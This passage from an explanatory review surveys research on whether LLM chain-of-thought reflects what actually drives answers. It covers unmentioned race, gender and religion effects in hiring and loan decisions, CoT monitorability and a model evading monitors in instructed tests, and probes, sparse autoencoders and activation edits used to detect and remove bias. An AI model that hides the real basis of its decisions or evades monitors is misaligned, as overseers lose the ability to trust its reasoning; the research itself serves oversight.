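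These percentages depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, so small differences between models mean little, but the range across models is much wider than 12.9 points.

Young also found that keywords related to the hints appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will usually see no mention of the hint. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter. A keyword search also can't distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting reliance on it.

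Researchers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. A model might answer "yes" to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", and give a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes such contradictions and finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other LLMs, but not entirely faithful.

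In all of these tests, a behavioural audit establishes what influenced the answer, and researchers check the written reasoning against it.

### Reasons for a hiring decision

Written reasoning did much worse in a hiring test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave LLMs IT workers' real résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

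With simple prompts, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When they used Meta's details, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

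Asking these three models to reason briefly before deciding removed the gap. It came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model in that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. An auditor who tried only the simple prompts would have passed all of these systems.

The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description.

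Karvonen and Marks searched the models' justifications for mentions of race or gender, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name reversed the model's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of those cases.

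The models often mentioned planted hints but never these names. Karvonen and Marks suggest a possible explanation, which is that reasoning is more faithful when a model needs the steps to solve a hard problem. A model can easily write a plausible reason for rejecting a résumé, whatever caused the rejection. Developers may also have trained the models to avoid citing race, which would keep race out of the written reasoning even if it still influenced the decision.

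*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such unmentioned influences. Like UNMASK, its system uses language models to propose features and then edits the inputs to test them. It shows an LLM 30 sample applications and asks which concepts might affect the decision. For each concept, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the concept and one without, and counts how often the decision changes.

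One test added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The sentence would produce a gap of that size if, for example, it changed 150 rejections to approvals and 57 approvals to rejections, since (150 − 57)/2,500 ≈ 3.7%. If religion had no effect, the two kinds of change should be about equally common. The system tests whether they are, and it uses a stricter threshold the more concepts it tries.

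The system then reads the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. It reports a bias as unmentioned if the model cites the concept in at most 30% of those responses. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of them. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

Across seven models, race and gender had unmentioned effects on hiring of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of Black and female candidates. The system also found influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as the ability to speak Spanish. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points and rarely cited the skill, but the other six models cited it too often for it to count as unmentioned.

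About a third of the effects the system reported across all its tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so some may not be real. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic influence, even one that may be justified. For example, speaking Spanish may be a good reason to interview someone for a job that involves Spanish-speaking customers.

### What developers report

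Developers want readable reasoning because they use it to monitor models for misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models of the time scored highly on both measures when tested on difficult benchmarks.

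High scores on both measures would not rule out the bias in the hiring study. Suppose a model rejects a candidate and writes that he lacks experience with cloud software. That explanation is legible, and a person could reach the same decision from it, even if the model would have overlooked the missing experience had the candidate had a different name. Emmons and colleagues present their measures as a complement to tests of models that try to evade monitoring.

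The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI adds that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so.

Astra also uses a looped design, which runs the model's internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until models reason in a form nobody can read. People would then have to examine the internal activity directly.

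### Linear probes

The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier that tries to read one fact from a model's internal activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an LLM represents the gender of the person in a biography. She runs the model on 1,000 biographies labelled by gender and records the activity of one layer at the last token as a list of numbers, a. She then fits the weights w and the constant c in

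P(woman) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + c)))

and tests the result on new biographies. This is ordinary logistic regression with the model's activity as its input. Concept tests for images start from the same kind of classifier.

If the probe predicts gender well, the activity contains information about gender, but the LLM may not use it for the decision. A model that screens applicants may represent gender only to write "she" in a summary. The researcher can test this by changing the activity along w and checking whether the decision changes. In many cases, a behavioural audit that swaps names and pronouns would answer the same question more directly.

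### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labelled examples, so the researcher must already suspect gender. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used on image networks, can list candidate concepts without such labels. The autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds the activity x from a large dictionary of directions, or features:

x = Σi fi(x) vi + b + ε(x)

Here vi is the direction of feature i, fi(x) is how strongly the feature is active, b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. If x̂ stands for the rebuilt activity, without the error, training minimises

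loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σi |fi(x)|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the activity is (3, 0.4), two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), b is zero and λ is 0.5. Using both features rebuilds the activity perfectly, and the loss is 0 + 0.5 × 3.4 = 1.70. Using only the first, at strength 3, leaves an error of 0.4, which is squared in the loss, but the total is slightly lower, at 0.4² + 0.5 × 3 = 1.66. The penalty therefore makes dropping the weak feature better than using it at full strength. The result is easier to read because only a few features are active on any text, but the penalty can also remove a faint signal that the model uses.

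To name a feature, a person or another LLM reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. One feature might respond to sentences about women and another to chemistry. Researchers hope that a shortcut will appear among the named features under a recognisable name.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such a list to repair a classifier. They trained it on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

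Their procedure, SHIFT, first finds the features that matter to the classifier. The effect of a feature on an input x is

effect = m(x | do(fi = 0)) − m(x)

where m measures the classifier's error and do(fi = 0) means switching the feature off. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. If a feature has a strength of 2 and the error changes by −0.3 per unit of strength, switching it off raises the error by about 0.6.

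This left 67 features. The researchers read the passages that activated each one and judged 55 to be unrelated to the occupation, including features that promoted words associated with women. They switched those 55 off and then, as an optional last step, trained the classifier further on the original data.

The table gives results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relation.

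| Classifier | Correct occupation (%) | Matches gender (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

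SHIFT removed almost all of the dependence on gender without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. The features were essential because the researchers could interpret almost none of the individual neurons they tried to judge instead.

Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works even if nobody knows the shortcut in advance. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, since the people who judged the features had planted the shortcut. A behavioural audit would also have found this fault easily. A developer could change "he" to "she" in a professor's biography, check whether the label changes, and add the edited biographies to the training data. SHIFT is more useful when a shortcut is hard to edit out of the text.

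*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later repeated the repair with an autoencoder specialised for rarer concepts, and worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. But the paper chose which features to remove by measuring their effect on gender predictions in the balanced set, so the improvement doesn't show that people can recognise the right features by reading them.

### Editing race and gender in the hiring models

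Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the hiring bias from the inside. They didn't need an autoencoder, because they already knew which attributes to look for. For race, they took the model's average activity on texts about White people and subtracted its average on texts about Black people. After adjusting for how much each number normally varies, they scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u. They did the same for gender, then changed the activity a at every token and layer:

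a′ = a − Σd (a · ud − bd) ud

The sum covers the two attributes d, and bd is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings along ud. If White names average 6 on the race direction and Black names average 2, the midpoint is 4, and every candidate then gets a reading of 4. P-ClArC, the method for suppressing a hospital tag, instead moves the reading to the average for clean pictures. Race has no equivalent of a clean picture, so the midpoint is the natural choice. Setting the reading to zero severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

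The researchers found the directions using short invented scenarios rather than résumés, yet the edit worked across different companies and prompts. It usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell by less than half a point for two of the four models, but by 1.1 points for the larger Gemma 3 model and 3.7 points for the smaller one. In settings that had no bias before the edit, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

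The behavioural audit had found the bias and showed that the repair worked. The internal edit helped explain one result that the audit alone had not. When the only sign of race in a résumé was membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

The gap could reflect race or something else about the colleges, such as their prestige. When Karvonen and Marks neutralised the race direction, which they had found without using any colleges, the gap shrank sharply. This suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race, though the direction may carry other information too.

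The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so the researchers could test it only on open models, not on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. An employer that pays for access to one of those three models cannot apply this fix. The study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description.

### Do autoencoders beat simpler tools?

SHIFT was a single success with a very small model. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested autoencoders more broadly on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained some probes on the raw activity of Gemma-2-9B and others on the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes.

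One study considered a practitioner who tries five standard methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options would improve the result. With plenty of data, the practitioner would pick an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Adding the probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some labels were wrong, autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression.

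They also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature seemed to detect the phrase "living room", with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on sentences translated into French. The feature responded mainly to the English words, which its label did not indicate.

Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar apparent advantage when the autoencoder probe used every token and the ordinary probe used only the last. The autoencoder probe then did better on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When they also gave the ordinary probe a good way to use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

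These comparisons concern concepts the researchers had labels for. Even if a feature list is no better than a probe at detecting a known concept, it could still help someone notice an unknown one. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for evidence of this in the datasets.

### Flagging faulty training data

Researchers started with CoLA, a collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One autoencoder feature responded to ungrammatical text. When the researchers read sentences that activated this feature but were labelled grammatical, they found that many were ungrammatical and had been mislabelled.

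Three LLMs judged 1,000 sentences to estimate how common labeling mistakes were. Their majority view contradicted 25% of the original labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the LLMs may be stricter than people, and some of the "mistakes" may be matters of taste.

On sentences where the LLMs disagreed with the labels, the single feature matched the LLMs considerably better than an ordinary probe did. The probe had probably learned to reproduce some of the labels' mistakes, whereas a single feature has less room to adapt to them. But the probe could also flag suspicious sentences, and most of those it flagged were ungrammatical too.

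In another dataset, the task was to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. The feature that did this best, with an AUC of 0.82, responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the texts and found that ChatGPT's were more likely to end in a full stop, while those by people were more likely to end in a space. A detector trained on this data could learn to rely on the last character and fail on text whose endings had been cleaned up.

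Here too, the simpler method could have revealed the problem. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Someone who suspects that the last character matters can check by counting how the texts end, which takes a few lines of code and no language model.

Autoencoders do have some practical advantages. Public websites already describe many features, and a list of features can separate several shortcuts that a single probe would blend together. However, the descriptions can be wrong. One feature identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an engineer who searched the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

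Both faults were in labelled datasets small enough to check by hand or with a short program. Finding a comparable fault in an LLM's training text would be harder, because a feature might flag millions of passages and there would be no labels to compare them with.

### One feature with two meanings

Even a correct description may fit only the data that people used to write it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it picks the masculine form. Researchers find a neuron that controls this choice and want to know whether the model assumes that doctors are men.

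Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that is active for each of them could represent "doctor" or "man". If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing the gender from the profession, which may be an undesirable bias, but if it represents "man", its activity alone is no evidence of such a bias. More examples of the same kind can't show which one it represents, but a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could.

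Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour on new inputs. They rate four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and find that none clearly meets all three standards. Autoencoders do worst on reproducibility, partly because the features they find depend on the text used to train them. In one case they cite, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

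They describe detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods, and warn that more varied training data may not remove such correlations. They see some promise in autoencoders when data are scarce or corrupted, citing a 2024 report by Kantamneni's team, but in its 2025 paper the team found no advantage on average in those conditions.

The same ambiguity affects SHIFT. When every nurse in the data is a woman, a feature that activates on nurses' biographies might represent either nursing or women. Marks and colleagues judged which it was by reading other texts that activated each feature, and testing on the balanced set later showed that their judgements were good. A developer with no biographies of male nurses or female professors could delete the same 55 features but could not run this test.
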